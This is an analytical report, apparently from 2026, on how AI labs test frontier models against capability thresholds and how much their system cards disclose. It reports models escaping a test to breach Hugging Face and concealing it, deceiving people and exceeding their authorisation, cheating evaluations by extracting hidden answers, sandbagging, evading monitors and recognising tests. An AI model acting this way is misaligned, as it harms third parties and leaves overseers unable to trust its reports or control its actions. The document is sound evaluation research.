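Over the next few weeks, experts tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that began when the browser opened a web file. The attack escaped the sandbox, the sealed-off area meant to contain malicious pages, and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, Astra started from an ordinary user account and gained full control. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached Critical.

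This is much stronger evidence than a benchmark score, since the model did what the threshold describes. The threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI's published examples cover a browser, an operating system and a set of flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. OpenAI still had to make the reasonable inference that a model capable of those attacks could manage many others.

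Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic had to determine whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. According to the system card, the model scored too high on most of the automated tests for the results to rule out this ability. Anthropic therefore based its decision mainly on an internal survey of its staff. None of the 16 participants believed that, within three months, better tools and supporting software could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for such a researcher. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold.

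There is a good case for asking the people who used the model every day on real research. They knew what a junior colleague does, including the parts that no benchmark covers. They might notice, for instance, that the model solves hard problems but loses track of a project after a few days.

The 16 survey respondents were colleagues who used the same tools and talked to one another, so their answers were not independent. They also worked for the company that was waiting for the result to decide on its product's release. Outsiders can't rerun the survey as they could a benchmark. The respondents also had to predict how much three months of engineering could add, which is hard because engineers have often been surprised by how much a model improves with better tools.

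In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the second part of his review of the model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release the model but described Anthropic's process as "breaking down" and doubted that it would reliably give the right answer for Opus 5. One of his examples is a test of whether the model could time rare harmful actions well enough to avoid detection. Anthropic had not elicited the model's best performance on the test and was less confident in the result, but it had no other test to use instead. Mowshowitz would assume that future models have the ability. This precaution, which OpenAI also took with GPT-5, is easier to defend than a low score that the testers distrust.

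### The decision on GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra despite rating it Critical in cybersecurity and High in both biology and AI self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper model launched with it, got the same ratings except in AI self-improvement, where it did not reach High.

The cybersecurity rating was no surprise after GPT-6 Astra. thezvi lists the five self-improvement tests, which OpenAI divides into an initial and a secondary stage:

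- **Internal Research Debugging** (initial): the model gets code and logs from failed OpenAI experiments and has to find out what went wrong.
- **KernelGen 1P** (initial): it writes a small program for an OpenAI chip that does a calculation faster than an existing program and gives the same output.
- **NanoGPT** (secondary): it tries to shorten the time needed to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy.
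- **PostTrainBench Lite** (secondary): it has a fixed amount of time and computing power to improve a trained model on a particular task.
- **MLE-Bench Revised** (secondary): it builds a machine-learning model from competition data, and OpenAI ranks the predictions against reference solutions.

These tests are close to real AI research, and the first uses OpenAI's own failures. But none of them measures what the threshold describes, the effect of giving every researcher in the company a good engineering assistant. A model could do well on all five and still be a frustrating assistant, perhaps because it misreports its progress. To measure that effect, OpenAI would have to compare how much researchers accomplish with and without the model.

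Mowshowitz thinks the tests don't give a great picture on their own but are good enough when combined with the experience of staff who use the model. He was struck by a very large jump on NanoGPT. But a general capability index showed only a small gap between Astra and Sol, although OpenAI put them on opposite sides of the line. Astra's rating is probably right, and an error there would do little harm because it would lead to more caution than necessary. Sol's rating deserves more scrutiny because an error there would lead to too little caution.

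In biology, a model's rating depends on which tests the lab counts. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate headings for the evaluations used to assess the High level, those used for the Critical level, and "additional informational assessments". Judging by the section numbers Mowshowitz gives, the work of Sequitur Research and SecureBio falls under the last heading. If so, Sequitur's finding of large improvements was background information for a decision that rested on OpenAI's own tests. Two leading experts found the model weak at thinking up threats, which supports a rating below Critical. Mowshowitz doubts that the model belongs at Critical in biology but is not confident. To begin preparing for a model that does, OpenAI has worked out four detailed scenarios.

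### Safeguards and restricted access

OpenAI can release a model rated Critical if it decides that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In April 2025, it had a written standard for safeguards at High but none for Critical. It set stricter requirements in the summer of 2026, while it was developing GPT-6 Astra, and then judged the model against them. The company therefore defined what was sufficient while it had a particular product waiting. The rating did lead OpenAI to delay parts of that model's development and release.

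OpenAI considered two ways GPT-6 Astra could cause serious harm: a criminal might use it for an attack, or the model might take unauthorised action by itself. To reduce the risk of criminal use, the company trained the model to refuse more requests, added filters and applied stricter rules to accounts it considered risky. It also extended the kind of monitoring it already used internally to customers' tasks, to guard against unauthorised action by the model. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may have to review what the model was about to do before it continues. When software uses the model through OpenAI's API, the task stops without an option to review and continue.

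OpenAI also built a test around the Hugging Face breach. It gave models the hardest tasks from a cybersecurity evaluation and placed tempting targets nearby to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. Both figures come from simulations without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. The results are good evidence of progress on the behaviour that caused the breach, though a model trained after the incident could be expected to do well on a test based on it.

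For GPT-6.2, OpenAI expanded this monitoring and strengthened the containment of models during training and testing. The self-improvement rating added the worry that a model doing AI research may get a chance to obtain passwords or copies of its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Mowshowitz acknowledged the new controls but did not expect them to be enough when they were needed most.

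Access depends on the customer. OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers for security professionals. Members of Daybreak Blue have fewer requests blocked when they use general models for defensive work, such as analysing malware or checking a fix. Daybreak Red is for people who also need to test attacks, and at launch only its members could use the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

For everyone else, GPT-6.2 Astra is an ordinary commercial product. OpenAI charges developers 20% less for input and output than it did for GPT-6 Astra. The new model also has stricter cybersecurity safeguards, which may interfere with some legitimate security testing, according to an EconoTimes report linked in the outlet's *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

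In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The stated reason was the model's behaviour, not its capability. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes failed to disclose what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and communicating with users.

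So OpenAI released models with Critical capabilities and withheld one for bad behaviour. This makes sense if capability determines how much protection a model needs and its behaviour is part of that protection. But OpenAI has published fairly precise definitions of its capability thresholds, and not of Jain's "bar" for behaviour. An outsider could not have predicted from the Preparedness Framework that GPT-6.1 Astra would fail and GPT-6.2 Astra would pass, especially since GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

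### Claude Opus 5.5 and the line between known and novel weapons

Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, for known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, for novel ones. OpenAI's High and Critical levels in biology make nearly the same distinction, so both companies concluded that their autumn models need safeguards against helping amateurs but cannot yet replace the expertise needed to develop a new kind of weapon.

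The CB-2 finding is negative, so it needs good rule-out tests, which are hard to design for this threshold. To test properly whether the model could stand in for world-class experts, Anthropic would have to compare it with some of them on work that nobody has done before, without anyone designing a weapon. Biologists have no way to watch a model succeed at the real task as safely as OpenAI's staff could watch GPT-6 Astra break into a browser.

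CB-1 and OpenAI's High level are easier to study because they concern people without expertise. Researchers can give novices harmless laboratory tasks that use the same techniques as weapons work and test whether an AI model helps them.

### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Language models already outscored experts on written benchmarks of laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, but those benchmarks don't test manual skill, such as keeping cells alive and uncontaminated for days. They also don't test how well a novice can use a model, since a novice may ask the wrong question or misunderstand a correct answer.

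The researchers randomly assigned 153 participants to attempt laboratory tasks with either AI models or only the internet. Together, the tasks resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The team registered its plans in advance, had independent judges assess the results, and finalized its statistical analysis before learning which group was which.

The main outcome was how many people completed the core sequence of tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group.

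A difference of one person is very weak evidence of an effect in either direction. A rough calculation from those counts puts the AI group's success rate at 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 2.8. The result is compatible with AI help cutting a novice's chances by three quarters or nearly tripling them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, the researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as they had.

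The individual tasks give a bit more information because more people completed them. The AI group did better on four of the five, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, but the interval includes anything from a modest hindrance to a large benefit.

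The trial is good evidence that a high benchmark score doesn't translate directly into laboratory success. If the models of mid-2025 had made most novices competent, even 153 participants would have been enough to show it. The result also bears on OpenAI's decision that August to treat GPT-5 as High in biology. OpenAI had said that it lacked definitive evidence, and the trial, which used models from the same period, didn't find any either. The precaution may still have been reasonable, because the trial's uncertainty interval includes the kind of help OpenAI was worried about.

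The trial can't show whether a current model has reached CB-1 or High. The models it tested are more than a year old, and both AI models and users' skill with them have changed since. The participants were novices, so the trial didn't measure the effect on experts, who matter most for novel weapons. Its baseline was the internet of 2025, while OpenAI's threshold uses the tools of 2021. A small average effect could also hide a large effect on a few determined novices, who are the people the threat scenario is about.

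Trials are also slow. The participants worked in the summer of 2025 and the results came out in February 2026, after the labs had replaced the models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra less than eleven weeks apart. A lab could still run trials regularly to check whether its quicker proxy tests predict anything about real laboratory work, but nobody appears to have published a trial with a 2026 model.

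## How reliable are the test results that labs report?

The test scores that labs compare with capability thresholds can be too low or too high. Testers may fail to draw out the model's full abilities, or may test a version that customers never use. The model may recognise the test and behave better than usual, underperform on purpose, or cheat. Much of the evidence for these problems comes from the labs' own system cards.

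### Weak elicitation

A score on a capability test is normally a minimum, because the model might do more with better prompts, better tools or more time. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke it in all 12 attempts, with a median time of about 15 hours and a median cost of $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. When the institute published the results, it stressed that the model could probably do more than it had seen.

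A setup error also made the same test easier. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the institute's admission that the error gave the models more access to internal systems than it had intended, though no login credentials. The 12 successes are therefore good evidence of what GPT-6.2 Astra can do once it is inside a network, but much weaker evidence that it could have got in.

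Weak elicitation matters most when a lab uses a low score to justify a release. Anthropic admitted that it had under-elicited Claude Opus 4.6 on the test of timing rare harmful actions. In another test, SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a harmful side task during ordinary work. Earlier Claude models often revealed the side task in their reasoning. Opus 4.6 was much better at avoiding this, but did worse than its predecessor in the two other conditions. Anthropic was confident that the lower scores were real, but thezvi noted that it did not explain why.

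Two experts in pandemic science tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards and found it weak at thinking up new biological threats. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes their instructions to use minimal, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialised knowledge might. This reasonably tests what a beginner could get from the model. But OpenAI's Critical level in biology partly concerns helping an expert develop a new threat, and an expert would push the model much harder. The experts' finding is therefore weaker support for a rating below Critical than it first appears.

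### Testing a different version

Labs keep changing a model and its safeguards until launch, so outside testers may test a version that customers will never use. SecureBio, for example, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before the launch, and tested several configurations. In one, OpenAI had switched off the biology classifiers, so only the model's own training could make it refuse.

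In one of its tests, SecureBio asks models for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant of Astra with the classifiers off refused 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The configurations with full production safeguards had refused every request throughout.

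SecureBio would have missed the fault if it had tested only the production version. The fault was worth fixing because a jailbreak might get past the classifiers, or OpenAI might disable them for a trusted customer. But if SecureBio had stopped after the first variant, its alarming 2.1% figure would have applied to a model that nobody could buy.

The UK institute, an outside tester, had three working days with an early snapshot of Opus 4.6, which thezvi thinks left time for little more than limited automated tests. The institute's findings apply to the released model only if later training changed nothing important.

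A model's name doesn't always identify the version that was tested. In August 2026 OpenAI put an updated GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT but kept the older version, under the same name, in its Codex coding product and ChatGPT Work. In the system card, OpenAI calls them the July and August versions, but a safety score for "GPT-5.6 Sol" without a month could belong to either. Results for a single version can also depend on who is using it. OpenAI noted in its post on the path to Astra that the cybersecurity results it showed for GPT-6 Astra came from Daybreak Blue access, not the default product.

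Published scores can also change after a launch. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI had changed several benchmark results in its Astra announcement by the evening after it first appeared, raising some of Astra's scores and lowering some for Anthropic's models. The new numbers may well be correct, but anyone who had copied the first table now had outdated scores.

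### Evaluation awareness

A test of a model's behaviour is useful only if the model behaves roughly the same way outside the test. A model that recognises that a scenario is artificial (known as evaluation awareness) may refuse a harmful request that it would have carried out for a real customer. OpenAI acknowledges in a research post that evaluation awareness has already affected the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether models behave as their developers intend.

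The easiest way to look for evaluation awareness is to read the model's chain of thought for remarks such as "this looks like a test", which are called verbalised awareness. A model may also recognise a test without writing so, so researchers sometimes ask it directly whether a conversation is a test or real use.

Neither method shows whether awareness of being tested affects behaviour. To find out, researchers need to remove the awareness and see what changes. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, described one such experiment in his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. When researchers deleted the part of a model's reasoning in which it recognised a test, covert behaviour increased.

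Anthropic has used activation steering to try to remove a model's awareness of being tested. Researchers identify patterns of internal activity that represent the idea of being tested, then suppress them while the model works. In 2025, this made Claude Sonnet 4.5 much less likely to say it was being tested and in some cases increased misaligned behaviour, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. Even then, the model behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic concluded that awareness explained part, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's apparent improvement.

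Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less often than Opus 4.5 had, but Anthropic reported that it could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. The UK institute also found that Opus 4.6 raised the subject less often than Opus 4.5 but was better at recognising a test when asked. Counting these mentions would therefore have suggested progress while the underlying problem got worse.

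When Anthropic used steering to suppress Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from an operator. Results on other tests changed little. Anthropic took this as some evidence that the model might help with misuse more often in real use than in its evaluations. It also offered a more innocent explanation, which is that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots suspicious requests, and it might do the same with real users. The steering reduced what the model wrote about being tested much more than its unspoken awareness, as thezvi points out, so the experiment may have underestimated the effect.

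OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. It had already said in the GPT-6 Astra card that evaluation awareness limited what the alignment results could show about behaviour outside the tests. Neither statement lets readers correct the scores for this effect. A model that behaves well in 99% of tests might do so in 98% of real cases or in 80%, and a customer would want to know which.

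Labs can make their tests more realistic, as Anthropic did with Petri, a tool in which one AI model plays the user and probes another. Staff rewrote implausible scenarios and added a classifier to judge how realistic the scenarios were. Across 10 models, Anthropic found that both changes reduced how often models showed awareness of being tested, though a measure based on what models write could miss awareness that they don't express. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI instead tries to forecast misbehaviour by simulating the coding work that its staff give to models.

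### Sandbagging

A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, on a biology test looks less dangerous than it is and may reach the public with too few safeguards. Frontier models already have many of the skills needed to sandbag. They can often recognise a test, and they can imitate a less capable system.

Anthropic looked for sandbagging by Opus 4.6 in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability evaluations. The sample covered the final model, two partly trained snapshots and a version trained only to be helpful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each transcript for refusals, deliberate mistakes or signs that the model had considered either, and a researcher checked everything it flagged. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging by Opus 4.6.

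If Sonnet 4.5 caught every case of sandbagging, finding none in 1,000 transcripts would put the true rate below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The limit is higher for the released model, because only some of the transcripts came from it. Sonnet 4.5 is also likely to miss sandbagging when a model gives a plausible wrong answer and writes nothing about its reasons. Anthropic acknowledged that subtle, unspoken sandbagging could easily go undetected.

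GPT-6.2 Astra's biology results have raised the same suspicion, because OpenAI's own tests showed little change while Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio a mixture. The two outside testers were measuring different things:

- **Sequitur Research** used a simulated laboratory. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and check the results, a project that would take weeks in real life. It got no human help once it had started.
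- **SecureBio** mainly used difficult written questions and computer tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on questions about practical virology, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra and far above the experts' 21.6%. It also gained a little on human pathogens, but lost ground on molecular biology and on highly specialised biology.

These results don't necessarily contradict each other, because a model could easily get better at running a long project without getting better at answering exam questions. It is also hard to say how worrying Sequitur's result is, since OpenAI wrote in the card that the test did not yet have even an indicative threshold for concern.

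Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, has a different explanation. His best guess is that Astra sensed it was being evaluated and was less inclined to do well, which he would call sandbagging in effect, whether or not it was a conscious choice. He inferred this from the pattern of scores, and nobody measured it. SecureBio's results don't fit his explanation especially well. A model hiding dangerous knowledge would be expected to do worse on viruses and pathogens, but Astra improved there and did worse in general molecular biology. Refusals don't explain the drop either, because SecureBio left refused questions out of those scores.

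Comparing a model's dangerous abilities with closely related harmless ones is a good way to look for sandbagging, as Mowshowitz suggested in his earlier review of Opus 4.6. If a model can do advanced laboratory planning on harmless organisms but fails simpler questions about dangerous ones, its developer should find out why. Sequitur's large improvement on harmless organisms is one reason to run that comparison on GPT-6.2 Astra.

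### Models that grade their own family

Sonnet 4.5 checked Opus 4.6 for sandbagging. Both are Claude models, so one risk is favouritism towards a developer's own models, which Anthropic has warned about.

To test whether Opus 4.6 favours Claude when it grades transcripts, Anthropic labelled them as the work of Claude or of a different model and compared the grades. After adjusting for differences in content, it found only a small preference for Claude. thezvi objects that Opus 4.6 might recognise Claude's writing regardless of the label, in which case the experiment would measure the effect of the label but miss any bias towards Claude's style.

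Two models from one company may also share blind spots. If similar training has taught both that a certain kind of answer is acceptable, the grader will pass it even if it isn't biased towards its own company's models. In its work on Petri, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 judge each transcript independently. This is better because a mistake peculiar to one company's models should show up as a disagreement, though it won't catch mistakes that all three share.

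### Cheating: the case of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR measures AI models by their "50% time horizon", the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It gives the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and estimates how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Task length is the time a person would need. It does not measure how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

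In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than it had with any other public model tested in the same setup. METR (2026) defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests METR would use to check its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

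The estimate of Sol's ability then depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

| How cheating counts | What the rule assumes | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's normal rule) | The model could not have done the task honestly | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all: METR discards the attempt | The model was no more likely to cheat on tasks it would have failed | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
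| As success | Finding the loophole shows as much ability as doing the task | Over 270 hours | None given |

An invented example shows how much the rule for counting cheating can affect the result. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person eight hours. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 3 out of 10 and its time horizon would be below eight hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 7 out of 10 and the time horizon would be above eight hours. If the testers discard the attempts that involved cheating, the rate is 3 out of 6 and the time horizon would be exactly eight hours.

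Each assumption is doubtful. Sol may have taken some shortcuts on tasks it could have done properly, so counting every shortcut as a failure probably makes it look too weak. Counting them as successes probably makes it look too strong, since a model can find the answer to a programming task without being able to program. Discarding them could also skew the result, because a model may be most likely to cheat on hard tasks, and it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

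The discarded data explains why Sol's interval is so wide (13 to 11,400 hours). METR had estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The top of Sol's interval is nearly 900 times the bottom, compared with less than five times for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The estimates of 71 and 270 hours are also far longer than the longest tasks in the test.

METR's normal rule makes sense for a customer, who gains nothing from a program that only appears to work. It is less suitable for a safety decision, because the ability to find and exploit a loophole can itself be dangerous. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Treating that figure as the upper limit of what Sol can do would be a mistake.

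METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. The conclusion may well be right, but METR relied partly on the company's own results because the independent measurement had failed.

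### The Hugging Face incident

*OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a supposedly secure cybersecurity test, broke into Hugging Face's systems and tried to hide what they had done. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably been responsible.

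METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring system worked, rather than to steal the answers. Sol had done something similar in June, when it looked for a task's hidden tests, but this time the agents attacked another company.

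OpenAI had published its full card for GPT-5.6 on 9 July, two days before the attack began. It rated the models High in cybersecurity, not Critical, and called their safeguards its most robust yet. Readers could have learned from the card that the models were capable hackers, but would hardly have expected hundreds of agents to cooperate in an attack that nobody had requested.

METR's June post on Sol contained a more specific warning. OpenAI had told METR about internal incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour, and had also reported a higher rate of attempts to deceive people or get around restrictions. Some elements of the July incident, including concealment and the involvement of other agents, were therefore known before it happened. OpenAI paused some development afterwards, and California has since sued the company over its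 safety claims.

In its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in the test built around the incident, but it has elsewhere given 56% for what appears to be the same test. The discrepancy hardly affects the comparison with Astra, but it makes the exact figure hard to rely on. Astra's rate of 0% is more important, but it is harder to interpret because a model that recognised the trap would also avoid it.

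Other companies' tests have gone wrong too. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In September, it disclosed a fourth hacking incident, according to Reuters.

### How far candour helps

The labs revealed many of these weaknesses themselves. Anthropic admitted that its search for sandbagging could miss subtle cases, and OpenAI published the unfavourable results on GPT-6.2 Astra's evaluation awareness. A company that wanted only to reassure the public would not have made these disclosures, which critics such as Mowshowitz draw on heavily.

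METR makes a stronger version of this defence. It took some reassurance from the fact that OpenAI had noticed Sol's cheating and concealment and shared what it found, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR credited OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal use and its decision not to train against the chain of thought, since such training might teach a model to hide its intentions. The Hugging Face incident about two weeks later weakens the argument, because OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to establish that its own agents were probably behind it.

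Candour helps readers discount a doubtful score and gives outside researchers something to investigate. Sometimes it leads directly to a fix, as when SecureBio found the low refusal rate and OpenAI corrected it within days. But it cannot replace a missing measurement. Anthropic's warning about Opus 4.6 did not show how well the model could really time harmful actions, and the company still had to decide whether to release it.

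Readers also depend on the lab to look for a problem and then to report it. METR reviewed Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions or tone, but it advises the public not to treat its assessment as formal oversight.

Better results from future models could be harder to trust. METR warned in June that it might become more concerned if later models showed much less bad behaviour, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. Monitors that read a model's reasoning are becoming less reliable as models get better at evading them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that "understanding exactly what they can do gets harder" as models become more capable. According to METR, tests before release cannot establish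 whether a model has become safer or just better at evading the monitors, because that would take deep access to the lab's internal systems.

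## What do system cards leave out?

Readers can allow for a test's weaknesses only if the lab describes the test in enough detail to reveal them. Several studies have measured how much AI companies disclose, and most of the scores are low. But the studies mostly record whether a document mentions a subject, which is much easier to measure than whether the information is useful.

### Scores for disclosure

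In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined 100 model cards from the Hugging Face platform, covering many kinds of model, not only those from frontier labs. They rated each card's coverage of 11 subjects as detailed, mentioned only or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and performance metrics. About 65% addressed safety evaluation and about 60% addressed bias, though often only superficially. About 20% covered interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its answers. The researchers write that safety-critical subjects often appear in fewer than half of the cards, but interpretability is the only subject for which they give a figure that low.

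They also scored the documentation of 50 models, including some from frontier labs. Software searched the web for information on each model, and three language models voted on how complete it was. Information on safety tests and critical risks such as cyberattacks made up 45% of the score. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each satisfied. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were in a middle group of seven that averaged 36. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers could not tell whether a model had been trained on the answers.

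Both studies came out in December 2025, yet xAI is near the top of one and joint last in the other. They assessed different models, which may explain part of the gap. The index scored Grok 3, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), while Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the card for the later Grok 4.1. The studies also counted different things. In the index, 34 indicators concern the data, computing power and other resources behind a model, and only 10 concern its risks and the measures against them, so a company could score well while publishing very little about dangerous capabilities.

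The index average had been 58 in 2024, but the fall exaggerates how much companies' behaviour changed. The researchers rewrote the indicators, and six companies, including Anthropic, did not file their own reports, although every company had done so the year before. Some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

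The research firm SemiAnalysis applied a stricter test, counting only published safety results and not general claims to have tested a model. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the firm reviewed 857 models released by nine Chinese companies between 2021 and 15 September 2026 and found a safety result for 31 of them. Only nine had one by launch. According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), SemiAnalysis also did not apply a main model's results to its other sizes and versions, which probably lowered the share. The companies may have run tests that they did not publish, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American labs.

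Some products have no system card. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) covers 14 popular image and video generators. Midjourney and xAI's Grok Imagine had no public card. Among the generators with cards, only OpenAI's two Sora models had sections on child safety. The researchers warn that missing documentation does not prove a product lacks safeguards.

### What a reader needs to check a test

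*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a 28-point checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, developed in consultation with 23 experts, some from frontier labs. The checklist rates how well a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a lab could score well by fully describing a poor test.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the 28-point checklist to the 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed at the time. Some of the points are alternatives to each other, so only 23 counted. Of those, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and none of the three reports met the other seven. Google's report met at most 5 of 19 applicable points for any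 single test.

A reader first needs to know which version of the model the lab tested and which safeguards were on. A lab can say this in one sentence. In its card for Grok 4.6, xAI writes that results come from the final deployed version unless stated otherwise.

The reader also needs to know how the lab ran the test and how hard it tried to get the model's best performance. None of the three reports gave full details of elicitation. OpenAI ran a virology test in an easier format, in which the model picks one correct answer. It reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran the harder format it recommends, in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

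Scores vary more by chance when a test has fewer questions. If a model gets 60% on a test with 33 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 17 percentage points. With 330 questions, it is about 5. Anthropic's report on Opus 4 included a private 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge. It didn't include a sample question, so readers couldn't tell whether the test measured planning or only recall of facts.

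Scores are hard to interpret without a human baseline, meaning people's scores on the same test. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Readers of Google's report could see that the model had improved, but not that it had caught up with experts.

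The lab should also state in advance what result would change its conclusion. Otherwise it can decide what counts as dangerous after seeing the score. None of the three reports gave concrete conditions under which its conclusion would be wrong.

Finally, the reader needs to know about tests that the lab ran but did not report. Suppose there are four reasonable ways to run a rule-out test, and a dangerous model has an even chance of appearing safe on each. If the results are independent, a lab that runs all four has about a 94% chance (1 − (1/2)^4) of getting at least one reassuring result. It could publish only that result, describe it accurately and still mislead readers. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies have tested several variants of a model to get better scores on general benchmarks, but they raise the same problem in safety testing only as a possibility. Their summary checklist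 has no entry for unreported tests, so a reader could apply it to every test in a card without learning that others existed.

A public plan, registered before testing starts, would reveal such gaps. The format that Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) propose in *Evaluation Cards* includes a link to such a plan, but they found none in the records they collected for 635 benchmarks. Software gathers published results, traces each score to the exact test behind it and shows readers what is missing, so labs don't have another form to fill in. For example, it traces a claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on "MATH" to MATH-500, one benchmark in that family.

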